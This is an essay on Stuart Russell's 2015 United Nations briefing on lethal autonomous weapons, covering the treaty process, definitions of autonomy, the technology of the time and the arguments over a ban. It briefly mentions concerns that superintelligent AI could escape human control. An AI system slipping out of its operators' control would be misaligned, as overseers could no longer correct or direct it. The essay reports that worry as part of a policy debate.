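# Stuart Russell's 2015 briefing to the United Nations on autonomous weapons

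## The 2015 Geneva meeting and why Russell was invited

On 13 April 2015 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, briefed diplomats at the United Nations in Geneva on autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call them killer robots, and the UN uses the term lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) for those whose targets include people. Russell told the delegates that artificial intelligence was advancing quickly and that they should act soon. They were meeting for a week of talks, which could not themselves produce law, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons.

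### The treaty and its consensus rule

The CCW deals with weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately, but its main text bans none of them. *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (UN Geneva, 2015) describes the convention as an umbrella that sets out how states join and when the rules take effect. The prohibitions are in separate protocols, and members can add more. In April 2015 the treaty had 120 member states and five protocols, so a ban on autonomous weapons would have been the sixth. Campaigners already had their model in Protocol IV of 1995, which outlawed blinding lasers before any army had fielded them. Lawyers and diplomats use the term "preemptive ban" for a prohibition agreed before a weapon is in general use.

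CCW members decide by consensus, so one government can stop a proposal that all the others support. Human Rights Watch, in *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021), blamed the practice for the failure of that year's review conference, where a few countries held up work on incendiary and autonomous weapons. Consensus is more a habit than a written requirement. The delegates of 1980 adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. Article 8 of the treaty lets a majority of members call a negotiating conference, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged states to use this procedure. A state proposes a protocol in writing, the UN Secretary-General asks every member for its view, and the conference follows if a majority (currently at least 65) agrees. But the annual meetings that took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and 2014 worked by consensus,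 so any member could have blocked further discussion.

### From a human rights report to an arms control forum

Non-governmental organisations raised the subject first. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report on the dangers of fully autonomous weapons. The following spring, it and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a preemptive ban. Christof Heyns, a South African jurist and then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, gave the cause official standing. According to the Arms Control Association, he called for a moratorium on the weapons in an April 2013 report.

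Heyns presented the report to the UN's Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. Twenty states responded, and several, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States, wanted the CCW to handle the subject, as did Angela Kane, then the UN's disarmament chief. She later recalled pressing governments to move the discussion from the General Assembly's human rights committee to its disarmament committee, where sixteen countries then backed the CCW as the forum. Taking the subject to the CCW put it before the diplomats who write weapons law and gave each of their governments a veto.

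No state objected that November. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Campaign, described the decision and the first meeting that followed in *Report on Activities* (2014). She noted that a single objection would have blocked the mandate, and that 44 states had spoken publicly on the weapons for the first time in 2013.

The first meeting of experts ran from 13 to 16 May 2014 and left most of the hard questions open. Canada said autonomy was difficult to define because it is subjective. France thought it was too early to write a definition, and the United States saw "no clean dividing lines" on a spectrum of autonomy. Raja Chatila, a French roboticist, told delegates that machines would not manage realistic complex tasks in changing surroundings in the near future. Two other roboticists, Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey, debated whether such weapons were desirable. Arkin argued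 that they might behave more ethically than human soldiers and that a ban would be premature, though he supported a moratorium. Five states (Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan) asked for a ban. In November 2014 the members agreed, again by consensus, to meet for another week.

### Five days to discuss

The mandate for that week was narrow and did not allow the delegates to draft a protocol. The text published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, calls for "an informal meeting of experts of up to five days" to discuss questions about emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems. The chair would then report to the next annual meeting "under his or her own responsibility", so the report would not bind any government.

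Michael Biontino, Germany's ambassador, chaired the meeting. He knew the points of dispute from presiding over the 2014 technical session, and he circulated a "food-for-thought" paper in advance. Eight other ambassadors ran the individual sessions as "friends of the chair". Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, counted 90 states attending between 13 and 17 April: 76 members of the treaty, one that had signed without ratifying, and 13 outside it. Morley (2015), in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes*, gave 88, and Minor (2015), in *Prohibiting autonomous weapons systems*, gave 89. Thirty invited speakers opened the sessions. Ten were women, whereas all 18 speakers at the first meeting had been men.

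On Monday morning, 32 countries made general statements. Cuba, Ecuador and Pakistan called for a ban. Only Israel suggested that the weapons might bring benefits. According to Mark Gubrud's blog post for The New Atlantis (2015), China cited warnings by Russell and the physicist Stephen Hawking about superintelligent AI escaping control, so Russell's name had come up before he spoke. Over lunch, the Campaign held a briefing for delegations titled "Time for Swift Action". The technical session began at three.

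On Friday Biontino presented a 27-page report. The members were to decide in November whether to continue the talks, and the Campaign wanted them to set up a Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW's formal working body. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they set one up in 2016, after a third informal meeting.

### The legal vocabulary

Much of the week's discussion concerned a few principles of international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, including the protection of civilians. Distinction is the duty to tell combatants from civilians and attack only combatants. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military advantage expected. Precautions in attack requires commanders to take feasible steps to spare civilians. Welsh (2015) reported in *Battle lines drawn around the legality of 'killer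 robots'* that every delegation accepted that these principles apply to autonomous weapons. The delegations disagreed sharply over whether programmers could make a machine follow them.

States that thought existing law sufficient tended to point to weapons reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977, requires a state to check for itself whether each new weapon is legal. Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States raised these reviews on the first morning. Later in the week, India pointed out a practical problem with them. Armies add autonomy to existing weapons gradually, and without an agreed definition nobody can say which upgrade turns an old system into a new one that needs a review.

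Opponents of the weapons also drew on the Martens Clause, under which people keep the protection that basic humanity and public conscience demand even when no treaty covers their case. A state can therefore base a legal argument on moral objections to a weapon, even if the weapon could satisfy the rules on distinction and proportionality.

The most contested phrase of the week was "meaningful human control", the standard that a person must have real control over each use of force. Eighteen states showed interest in it in the general debate. France found it "too vague", and the United States preferred its own formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Acheson (2015) took the phrase to mean that people must be engaged in analysing the target area, choosing the targets and using the force. Her editorial, *The ethics of action*, appeared in a newsletter that campaigners published during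 the meeting. Israel observed that even the phrase's supporters understood it differently. Some took it to mean that a person must oversee each attack as it happens, which rules out autonomous weapons. Others thought that limits set by a person beforehand might be enough, which would let an army accept the standard and still field the weapons.

### Russell's route to the meeting

Outside computer science, Russell was best known for the leading textbook on artificial intelligence, which he wrote with Peter Norvig of Google. He had also spent more than a decade working on methods for verifying that states comply with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Few AI researchers had experience with verification, and it was relevant to a question raised after his talk about whether anyone could inspect a weapon's software.

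Russell came to the subject through campaigners. In a memoir published in *Issues in Science and Technology* in 2022, he recalls a "puzzling email" of February 2013 from Human Rights Watch, on whose Northern California committee he already sat. The organisation, which had spent decades investigating atrocities by human beings, wanted his support for a campaign against robots. It argued that a robot might mistake children with toy guns for combatants, and would lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from killing civilians. Russell suggested starting smaller, with a professional code barring computer scientists from designing algorithms that can decide to kill people, and thought any normal person would agree to it.

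Russell writes that he was invited to Geneva as an AI expert, and he remembers having three jobs: to clear up the confusion about the word "autonomy", to assess whether autonomous weapons were feasible, and to weigh the arguments for and against using them. His account is plausible because these jobs closely match the disputes left over from May 2014. However, in its earlier notice *2015 CCW meeting on killer robots*, the Campaign announced only that Russell had agreed to speak on increasingly autonomous and complex functions and their use in weapons, now and in the future, which covers the first two jobs. The programme left the military advantages and disadvantages to Tuesday's speakers. Either the organisers had asked Russell for more than the notice mentioned, or he took on the third job himself. He admits that, in his "naïveté", he saw the talk as a chance to steer the discussion.

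Yvette Stevens, Sierra Leone's ambassador, chaired the Monday session, which was meant to review the "state of play" in the technology. Russell shared the session with Andrea Omicini of the University of Bologna and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre had also spoken in 2014. He had worked in the Pentagon for five years and, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots noted, had co-written the 2012 directive that set American policy on autonomy in weapons. Gubrud saw him as the counterweight to Russell, and their positions did differ. Scharre openly discussed the risks of autonomous weapons but proposed that states negotiate "rules of the road" for them.

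### The surviving records of the talk

UNODA's *Réunion d'experts de 2015 sur les systèmes d'armes létales autonomes*, the UN's archive page for the meeting, lists a slide presentation under Russell's name, while Scharre supplied a written text. The slides are good evidence of what the delegates saw but weaker evidence of how Russell put it. There was no webcast, and the best source for his wording is the UN's audio recording, which Welsh's article links to.

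Gubrud posted the first written account the day after the talk. It is vivid and contains direct quotations, which makes it the most useful of the summaries, but it is also partisan. On the morning of Russell's talk, Gubrud had read out the opening statement of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a founding member of the Campaign (ICRAC, 2015). He wrote with relish that Russell had "scared the assembled diplomats out of their tailored pants", and he suspected Scharre of wanting to disarm the critics.

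Welsh's piece, published on 24 April, covers the whole week and stays somewhat detached from both camps. It paraphrases Russell in only a few sentences but includes a caveat that a campaigner might have left out. Russell stressed that superhuman recognition of faces and gaits did not yet mean that a robot could tell a combatant from a civilian.

Wareham's report followed on 4 June. She worked from statements posted online and from notes by the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and one of Docherty's students, all of whom supported a ban. The notes were imperfect, as the report mentions questions from six states after the Monday talks but lists seven, China being the extra one. More seriously, the report's paragraph on Russell comes after the list of questions and doesn't separate his talk from his answers. ICRAC had asked him where AI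 researchers stood on the weapons, so the lines about their position may well come from his reply.

The accounts differ on this point. According to Gubrud, Russell noted that major professional organisations had already begun to repudiate killer robots. In Wareham's version, the AI and robotics community was still in the process of taking a position. In November, Human Rights Watch (2015) described several associations as "moving toward votes". The two more cautious accounts agree, and Gubrud's is probably overstated. The Carnegie Council's later *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* calls Russell, Omicini and Scharre "industry experts", which none of them was, and credits all three with the plea for quick action that Wareham attributes to Russell alone.

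Russell's memoir, written seven years later, is the fullest account of what he was trying to do but the least reliable guide to what he said. It moves from the technology of 2015 to drone displays of the 2020s within a paragraph, and it mixes the arguments of that April with statements officials made in 2017 and 2019. It also says that the Human Rights Watch report, *Losing Humanity*, grew out of the 2013 UN report, when it had appeared months earlier. Russell writes that he came "over time" to see the focus on accidental targeting of civilians as a strategic mistake. But he already largely held that view in Geneva, where, according to Welsh, he told the meeting that whether robots could comply with humanitarian law was the wrong question.

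## Russell's assessment that autonomous weapons could soon be built

In his briefing, Russell defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. He has since called this the UN's definition, but the CCW had not adopted any. Human Rights Watch (2015) had told an AI conference that January that no agreed definitions existed, and Welsh found no agreement on the meaning of "autonomous" at the end of the Geneva week. According to Wareham, however, Russell told the meeting that defining autonomy was "straight-forward" and should not prevent an agreement.

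### The chess comparison

Russell explains autonomy by comparing the weapon to a chess program. People write the program and start it, but the game soon reaches a position nobody has seen before, and the program works out for itself which piece to move and which enemy piece to take. The programmers cannot have planned those moves, and a good program will beat them at the game. An autonomous weapon likewise picks its target using images its camera takes after launch, which the person who launched it could not have seen beforehand. The weapon does not need self-awareness or malice to do this.

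None of the three written accounts from 2015 reports Russell making this comparison, but in his memoir he connects it with his Geneva talk. It also appears in *Remarks on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems to the Tweede Kamer* (Russell, 2019), a statement to the Dutch parliament that he said followed the outline of his 2015 and 2017 UN addresses. He probably used it in at least one of those addresses.

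The Dutch statement also gives a more exact test, under which a weapon is autonomous if an algorithm selects its specific targets from sensor data and no person identifies and approves them, either in advance or when the weapon detects them. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous under this test because its pilot chooses what to hit. An anti-missile system is autonomous, but Russell does not want to ban it, since its targets are missiles.

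Israel described the same machines differently. LAWS "will not actually be making decisions or exercising judgment by themselves", its delegation said on the Wednesday, because they will operate as people have designed and programmed them. Russell and the Israelis agreed that people write the rules and the machine applies them to whatever it detects. They disagreed about which of these steps is the decision. The delegation went on to argue that developers and commanders should be held responsible, and its description supports that view. But someone who writes a rule for recognising soldiers has not chosen to attack any particular person, and cannot check whether the rule has picked out the right one. Russell's account is therefore more useful for deciding which weapons attack targets that no human has chosen.

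### The British definition

The UK's definition was much more demanding. Its 2017 doctrine, quoted in Watts's *Written Evidence* to a House of Lords committee, defined fully autonomous weapons as "machines with the ability to understand higher-level intent", able to decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. An officer could give such a machine a general aim and leave it to work out what the officer wanted. No chess program has that kind of understanding. Watts objected that the standard might be unattainable and that other states used different definitions.

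Russell made a similar complaint to the same committee in June 2023. He said that Britain classed most of what other countries call autonomous weapons as "automated" (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). A ban that used the British definition would therefore cover an "empty set", and Britain could promise never to build such weapons without giving anything up.

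Delegates in 2015 were describing the same arsenals but could not agree on whether autonomous weapons existed, largely because they defined them differently. The UK said that they "do not exist and may never exist". It listed ten questions that its targeting staff ask when they validate a target, and argued that no programming then foreseen could answer them. The same day, Scharre's think tank, the Center for a New American Security, told the meeting that "we already have weapons that can select targets without human intervention". Denmark and the Czech Republic maintained that there were none yet, while Palestine and Pakistan were willing to count ordinary drones. The United States said in its *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* (2015) that it had come to talk about "future weapons".

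The British Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) warns that the meanings of "automated" and "autonomous" differ considerably between countries, and says that the British definitions are tied to national policy on autonomous weapons and to the UK's reading of international law. The ministry softened its position the next year. *Shifting definitions* (2018), by the British campaign group Article 36, attributed the change to pressure from civil society and members of parliament. The 2017 doctrine has since been withdrawn. By October 2022, according to POST's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing for the British parliament, the government's defence laboratory defined autonomy as a system's use of AI to determine its own course of action, which is broad enough that it could cover a chess program.

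Some of Russell's allies thought he made the matter sound too easy. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who also campaigned for a ban, told Communications of the ACM that an "autonomous" weapon is hard to define, and that imprecision early on leaves diplomats room to negotiate. Russell's definition is clear enough as a concept, but a treaty would still have to deal with borderline weapons, such as a missile that a pilot fires at a column of vehicles but that selects which one to hit.

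### What computers could do in early 2015

Russell then described what machines could already do. Gubrud's post for The New Atlantis quotes him as saying that deep learning, which trains layered networks of simple computing units on large numbers of examples, had brought "human-level performance in face and object recognition with a thousand categories", and that aircraft flight control was already "super-human". Welsh's article instead reports him as saying that machines could recognize faces and people's gaits at superhuman levels. Gubrud's version is better evidence of Russell's wording because it is a quotation and Welsh's is a paraphrase, though Russell may have made both claims at different moments.

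The research of the time lends some support to both versions. The thousand categories match those of ImageNet, a contest in which programs label photographs and get five guesses at each. The 2012 winner missed the right label about 15 per cent of the time. In February 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94 per cent, just below a human annotator's 5.1 per cent, and a Google team soon did slightly better. Programs had a clearer lead on faces. Google's FaceNet, published that March, was 99.63 per cent accurate on a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person. People had scored about 97.5 per cent on closely cropped versions of the pictures.

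These were narrow victories. The human figure for ImageNet came mainly from one trained annotator, and the categories included about 120 breeds of dog, which few people can tell apart. The contest also did not test whether a system could recognize a soldier in a photograph, and Russell warned the delegates not to infer from the results that it could.

Russell's claim about speed was about how often a machine can sense its surroundings and respond. A camera that takes a thousand frames a second supplies a new image every millisecond, and Russell put the computer's cycle times "in the millisecond range". People take roughly a fifth of a second to react to something they see.

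He also showed a clip of small quadcopters from the laboratory of Vijay Kumar, a roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania, building a structure together on a schedule set entirely by algorithms. The clip was good evidence that such machines could be coordinated and controlled, but weaker evidence that they could operate autonomously outdoors, because Kumar's quadcopters relied on cameras fixed around the room to track their positions, and a battlefield would not have these.

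### The argument from components

In his memoir, Russell argues that autonomous weapons could soon be built because their components already existed. Such a weapon needs a mobile platform, and by 2015 engineers had built aircraft, boats and ground vehicles of many sizes that could move without a driver. It also has to perceive its surroundings, and software on experimental self-driving cars could already track people and vehicles in video, while robots could map a neighbourhood or the inside of a building. For tactical decisions, Russell pointed to programs that played multiplayer video games. Remotely piloted drones already carried weapons. He thought the only remaining step was to combine these components, and that this would not be difficult.

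A month after the briefing, in an essay for *Nature*, Russell cited two programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as signs of where the work was heading. Fast Lightweight Autonomy aimed to make small rotorcraft fly fast through cities and buildings without the outside help that laboratory machines had. Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment, or CODE, aimed to let teams of aircraft carry out every step of a strike mission when jamming had cut their contact with a commander.

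The two programmes support different parts of his argument. Fast Lightweight Autonomy dealt with navigation, and a drone that can navigate a building may be unable to choose whom to attack. CODE was closer to a weapon because it covered finding and engaging targets, but according to DARPA's announcement, the aircraft would work under "a single human mission supervisor". Neither programme showed that the United States had decided to let software choose human targets.

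Russell argued that an autonomous weapon is easier to build than a self-driving car. He told the Dutch parliament in 2019 that a car has to operate without error in a very wide range of complex situations. He later told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that a weapon needs no common sense about what to do when a policeman and a flock of sheep are on the road at the same time. He said a car needs "eight 9s" of reliability, or 99.999999 per cent, while a typical weapon needs one nine, or 90 per cent, "if that". In his memoir, he wrote that 80 per cent is enough for military purposes and that a commander who worries about failure can send several weapons instead of one.

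The comparison with cars is persuasive about engineering, as long as a failure only means that the weapon misses. If a failure kills a bystander, 80 per cent reliability looks much worse, and whether such a weapon could be lawful is a separate question. A weapon also faces deliberate opposition, which a car normally does not. Russell told the committee that an opponent who knew the recognition software could print a pattern on a tank that would make the weapon classify it as an ostrich, or disguise a lamp post as a tank. Demonstrating each part separately also does not prove that the whole weapon will work. Darren Ansell, who spoke at the 2015 meeting the day after Russell, warned that missing requirements, faulty code and inadequate testing could all lead to unintended deaths.

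### The rival timescales

Russell's timescale was far shorter than those of both the campaigners and the governments.

| Who | When | Forecast | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch and 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners | By 2015 | "Could be developed within 20 to 30 years" | Russell |
| Russell's robotics colleagues | About 2015 | "18 months, tops" | Russell |
| The UK delegation | April 2015 | "May never exist" | Wareham |
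| The Russian ambassador | November 2017 | Not "for another 25 or 30 years" | Russell |

Three of the four forecasts come from Russell's memoir, and he does not name the colleagues. The forecasts also concern different things. The roboticists seem to have meant the time a competent team would need to build a working weapon from existing parts, which is a poor guide to when an army would trust one. The British forecast depended on how Britain defined full autonomy. Russell recalls that the Ministry of Defence thought some degree of autonomy was "probably achievable now" in certain scenarios, which is compatible with the British forecast if such a weapon did not count as fully autonomous.

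The Russian ambassador's reply came after another presentation by Russell, at the CCW meeting where he also showed the film *Slaughterbots*. Russell says the ambassador angrily asked why the delegates were discussing science fiction. Earlier that year, a Turkish manufacturer had unveiled a small armed drone called the Kargu and, according to Russell, advertised it as capable of autonomous hits on human targets. If the advertisements were accurate, the ambassador's forecast was already wrong when he made it.

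### Libya and the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2, a later version, became the most cited example of an autonomous weapon used in combat. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that forces in Libya had used it against retreating fighters in 2020. Russell writes in his memoir that the fighters were autonomously "hunted down and remotely engaged". The quoted words are the panel's, but Russell added "autonomously", and the panel had left open whether the weapon acted autonomously in the attack.

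The panel wrote that remotely operated combat drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had pursued the convoys and troops, but it did not specify which weapon carried out which attack. It said the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, a strong claim about their capabilities. However, it described no particular strike in which a Kargu-2 had selected a person as a target, and it attributed no deaths to the weapon.

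Turkey denies that the Kargu was ever autonomous. Russell told the Lords committee that at a CCW meeting in May 2023, the Turkish ambassador read a prepared statement accusing the international community of slander and insisting that nobody had ever claimed the Kargu was autonomous. Russell had saved the original advertisements from an internet archive. They are good evidence that the claim was made, but weaker evidence that it was true, because manufacturers exaggerate and an advertisement cannot show how soldiers used the weapon in Libya.

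### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced far more evidence, but most of it concerns machines that do only part of what Russell described. In 2023 he spoke of human-piloted drones there, which dropped grenades on trenches and directed artillery fire. He expected human pilots to remain more effective at small scale for the foreseeable future.

Jamming gave both armies a reason to automate more. With terminal guidance, a pilot picks the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, even if the radio link fails. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from between 10 and 20 per cent to around 70 or 80 per cent. People still decided whether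 to use force. By Russell's test, such a drone is no more autonomous than a guided missile, because a person has approved the specific target.

Russia's V2U drone may have gone further. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in June 2025 that the drone could use AI to search for and select targets by itself. This is close to Russell's definition, though the claim comes from Russia's enemy. Investigators can learn from captured drones what a weapon is equipped to do, but seldom whether a person chose the target in a given attack, or whether the software was looking for vehicles or people.

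Russell has been somewhat inconsistent about how far the technology has come. In his 2022 memoir, he calls fully autonomous weapons "a reality" and says armies already use them. A year later he told the Lords committee that most AI researchers were surprised by how slowly the weapons had arrived, and noted that the Manhattan Project had taken only about two years. He attributed the delay partly to caution, since American policymakers he had met worried about violating the law of war, and partly to the best AI researchers' reluctance to work on software that decides to kill. By that account, his colleagues were right about the engineering in 2015 but gave too little weight to the institutions that would have to buy and use the weapons.

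## The argument for a ban and the case against it

In arguing for a ban, Russell expected the software in autonomous weapons to improve, and he asked what would happen once many states had built weapons around it. His case did not depend on the weapons working badly. Many campaigners in Geneva argued that a machine could not tell civilians from combatants, but that argument gets weaker whenever the software improves.

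### The end point of the arms race

According to Gubrud in The New Atlantis, Russell complained that the whole discussion was about near-term weapons and whether they would be acceptable. He wanted delegates to ask "what is the end point of the arms race" and whether humanity should want to get there. Welsh reports that Russell thought the consequences of a robotic arms race mattered more than whether robots could comply with humanitarian law. This is the best documented part of the argument because both a campaigner and a more detached observer recorded it.

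Russell also told the delegates that physics, not AI, would limit what the weapons could do. He seems to have meant that perception and planning would soon be good enough, and the remaining limits would be things like weight and payload. Because a small drone cannot carry much firepower, he suggested that it would aim for vulnerable parts of the body such as the eyes or, if necessary, pierce the skull with one gram of shaped explosive. He disliked the film image of a metal humanoid because such a machine would be "embarrassingly slow, inaccurate, and ineffective" compared with what engineers could soon build. In Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?* he also rejects the Predator and Reaper drones as a guide to future autonomous weapons, because their designers built them around remote pilots.

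Gubrud also reports that Russell raised "long-term concerns about the controllability of artificial intelligence" and asked whether people should begin by arming it. Only the first part is in quotation marks, so the question may be in Gubrud's wording. This concern is separate from the rest of Russell's argument, which is about weapons that do exactly what their owners want. A delegate who thought uncontrollable AI far-fetched could still accept the rest of the argument.

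### Scalability

Russell thinks the arms race would end badly because autonomous weapons are scalable, meaning that the number of attacks can grow without more people to carry them out. In *Robots in war*, Russell (2016) compared them with Kalashnikov rifles. A million rifles can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, and those soldiers need something like a nation-state to support them. By contrast, a few people could acquire and program a million autonomous weapons.

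In his 2019 statement to the Dutch parliament, Russell estimated that one container truck or cargo aircraft could carry about a million small autonomous weapons, which would need only two or three human operators in total. He put the number of operators needed for as many remotely piloted weapons at two or three million.

Russell called this "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy", but autonomy removes only the need for human operators. Somebody still has to pay for the weapons, build them and get them near their targets, and the defenders will try to shoot them down. Autonomous submarines need no crew either, but nobody will launch a million of them. The argument is therefore strongest for small weapons that target people. Russell came close to accepting this when he later discussed a compromise that would ban only weapons below a certain size.

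Russell probably raised scalability in the talk in some form. He says in his memoir that he worked out this future while preparing for the meeting, and nine months after it he called scalability the weapons' primary strategic impact. However, the figures date from 2019, and none of the three people who wrote about the talk in 2015 mentions scalability.

Russell has since added that scalable weapons lack the barrier that has held back nuclear war. No state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and using one would cross an obvious line. An attacker could increase the death toll from 100 to 1,000 and then to 100,000 by sending more autonomous weapons. The attacker could also leave buildings intact and choose victims by age, sex or ethnic group.

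### The biological weapons precedent

Russell doubted that moral arguments would persuade governments that distrusted one another's morals, so he appealed to their self-interest. He argued that if the major powers began mass production, the weapons would reach the international arms market, where terrorists and criminal organisations could buy them. A software update or a successful hack could also change the balance of power between two robot-armed countries overnight, or turn a country's weapons against its own population.

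Russell's precedent is the American decision to give up biological weapons. In 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists warned President Lyndon Johnson that these weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap and widespread means of mass extermination. Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, became convinced that they would ultimately make the United States less safe and renounced them unilaterally in 1969. Britain then helped start the negotiations that led to the Biological Weapons Convention. Russell infers that the American and British governments have accepted his argument before.

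The comparison works well for swarms of cheap drones, which would let a small group threaten a powerful state, but less well for other autonomous weapons. Nixon gave up weapons of doubtful use on the battlefield and kept his nuclear deterrent. An army might find autonomy useful in a handful of expensive aircraft, so a government could agree with Russell about the swarms and still want the aircraft.

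### Existing law and weapons reviews

The British government thought a new treaty unnecessary. The Independent that week quoted a Foreign Office spokesperson who did "not see the need for a prohibition" because humanitarian law "already provides sufficient regulation for this area". In a letter of 1 May 2015, quoted in Article 36's *UK should clarify policy, support new law on autonomous weapons* (2016), the government said that it had no plans to develop lethal autonomous weapons systems and that its weapons would always be under human control. Its delegation told the meeting that it saw no "utility in a fully autonomous weapon system", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Second multilateral meeting opens* (2015).

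Britain considered autonomous weapons useless but opposed a ban on them, partly because it defined them narrowly. *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW* (Boulanin, 2016) quotes the British doctrine then in force, under which autonomous systems "will in effect be self-aware". According to Welsh, the British also thought that programming might one day count as an acceptable form of human control, and they did not want to rule out research that could reduce civilian casualties.

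On Wednesday, two lawyers, William Boothby, a retired British air commodore, and Eric Talbot Jensen of Brigham Young University, defended relying on existing law. Both rejected a ban and a moratorium, and recommended weapons reviews instead. On this view, weapons that can comply with the law need no ban, since using those that cannot is already illegal. Kathleen Lawand of the International Committee of the Red Cross supported reviews but thought they left too much to individual states, which might apply the law inconsistently. China asked why governments had negotiated the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention if the duty to review weapons already existed. Human Rights Watch recalled that military lawyers had also called the bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions unnecessary.

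Reviews also cannot address Russell's main concern. The U.S. Delegation (2015) explained that a weapon fails an American review if its intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, if it is inherently indiscriminate, or if it belongs to a class already banned by law. A small drone that reliably killed only soldiers could pass all three tests, and the reviewers would not consider what would happen if fifty countries each owned a million of them.

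Israel and the United States went further than Britain and suggested that the weapons might do some good. Israel asked states to keep "an open mind" and said that prudent use "may even promote compliance" with humanitarian law. The United States said that advances had made weapons more precise and in many ways less likely to harm bystanders, and that LAWS "may continue this trend". It added that they might also make governments more willing to send peacekeepers. It considered the Martens Clause relevant to the ethics but did not think the clause outlawed any particular weapon.

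The U.S. delegation had said on Monday that its 2012 directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of autonomous weapons. The directive allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks without higher-level approval, but required that approval for them to select people as targets. Russell later wrote that the directive "specifically prohibits" the autonomous selection of human targets, without mentioning that it could be approved.

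### Scharre's rules of the road

Gubrud thought Scharre discussed the risks of autonomous weapons mainly to blunt criticism of them. Scharre's text, CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), is more even-handed than that suggests. He defined the weapons much as Russell did, and used the chess computer Deep Blue to show that a machine can act on its own without being self-aware.

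Scharre saw three reasons why an army might want autonomous weapons. The first was speed. At least 30 countries already had defensive systems that could fire at incoming rockets and missiles under human supervision, because people were too slow. The second was that an enemy could jam the link to a human operator, though he noted that a person could approve new targets over a link no faster than a 1990s dial-up modem. The third was the fear that other countries would build them first, which fits Russell's argument well because it is a reason for an arms race rather than a benefit of the weapons.

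Like Russell, Scharre thought the debate had neglected strategic questions in favour of humanitarian ones. He said some things are "legal and moral, but unwise". He reminded delegates of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes as trading algorithms interacted too fast for people to intervene. Autonomous weapons might start a "flash war" in the same way. Since governments were unlikely to share their algorithms, he proposed that they discuss "rules of the road" for autonomy in weapons.

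Gubrud adds that Scharre wanted people involved as a "human fuse" in case things went wrong and as a "moral agent". Neither phrase is in the published text, so Scharre may have improvised them. He did hold the moral view later. Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity* reports his account of encountering a little girl. He believed a robot programmed to follow the rules of war would have fired at her.

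Speaking for ICRAC, Gubrud asked whether talks about such rules would do as much to legalise killer robots as to make them safe. The rules and the ban also address different dangers. Rules of the road might keep two navies' machines from starting a war by accident, but they would not stop a government from deliberately sending a million drones into a city. An accidental clash between the navies' machines could still happen under a ban limited to weapons that target people.

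### Protecting civilians

In January 2016, Russell gave his fullest answer to the claim that robots would spare civilians. He said the claim depended on the assumption that autonomous weapons would have exactly the same opportunities to kill as human soldiers, which was like assuming that armies would use cruise missiles only where they had once used spears. For example, if a weapon halves the civilian deaths in each attack but is so cheap that commanders attack three times as often, total civilian deaths rise by half.

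He also found the claim inconsistent. Its supporters thought that the trained soldiers of civilised nations broke the rules so often that robots would do better, yet they expected that dictators and terrorists would never use robots to break those rules.

This is a strong reply to a general promise of humane warfare, but a weaker one to the American position that states should judge each weapon in its particular context. A supervised gun guarding a remote base might be safer than a frightened sentry. To justify banning it, Russell has to show that allowing it would lead to worse uses, which is plausible but hard to prove in advance.

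Greece raised a harder problem for the other campaigners in the *Statement by Greece at the CCW Meeting of Experts* (Permanent Mission of Greece in Geneva, 2015). The delegation assumed, for the sake of argument, that future weapons could fully comply with humanitarian law. It could then think of no legal basis for a ban except the Martens Clause, which it doubted would be enough. Russell's argument avoids this problem because states are free to give up a lawful weapon that endangers them.

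### Inspection and civilian technology

When ICRAC asked about inspecting software, Russell said, according to Wareham, that it should be possible to tell from a weapon's software or hardware whether it allows for meaningful human control. He is probably right about a weapon that an inspector can physically examine. If it has no radio link, for instance, nobody can approve its targets after launch.

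A remotely piloted drone may already have the camera, computer and explosive that an autonomous one needs. The only difference might be a step in the program that waits for a person's approval, and the owner can delete that step after an inspection. Governments may not show inspectors their code at all. Russia doubted on Friday that countries developing the technology would be open about it, given the commercial interests involved.

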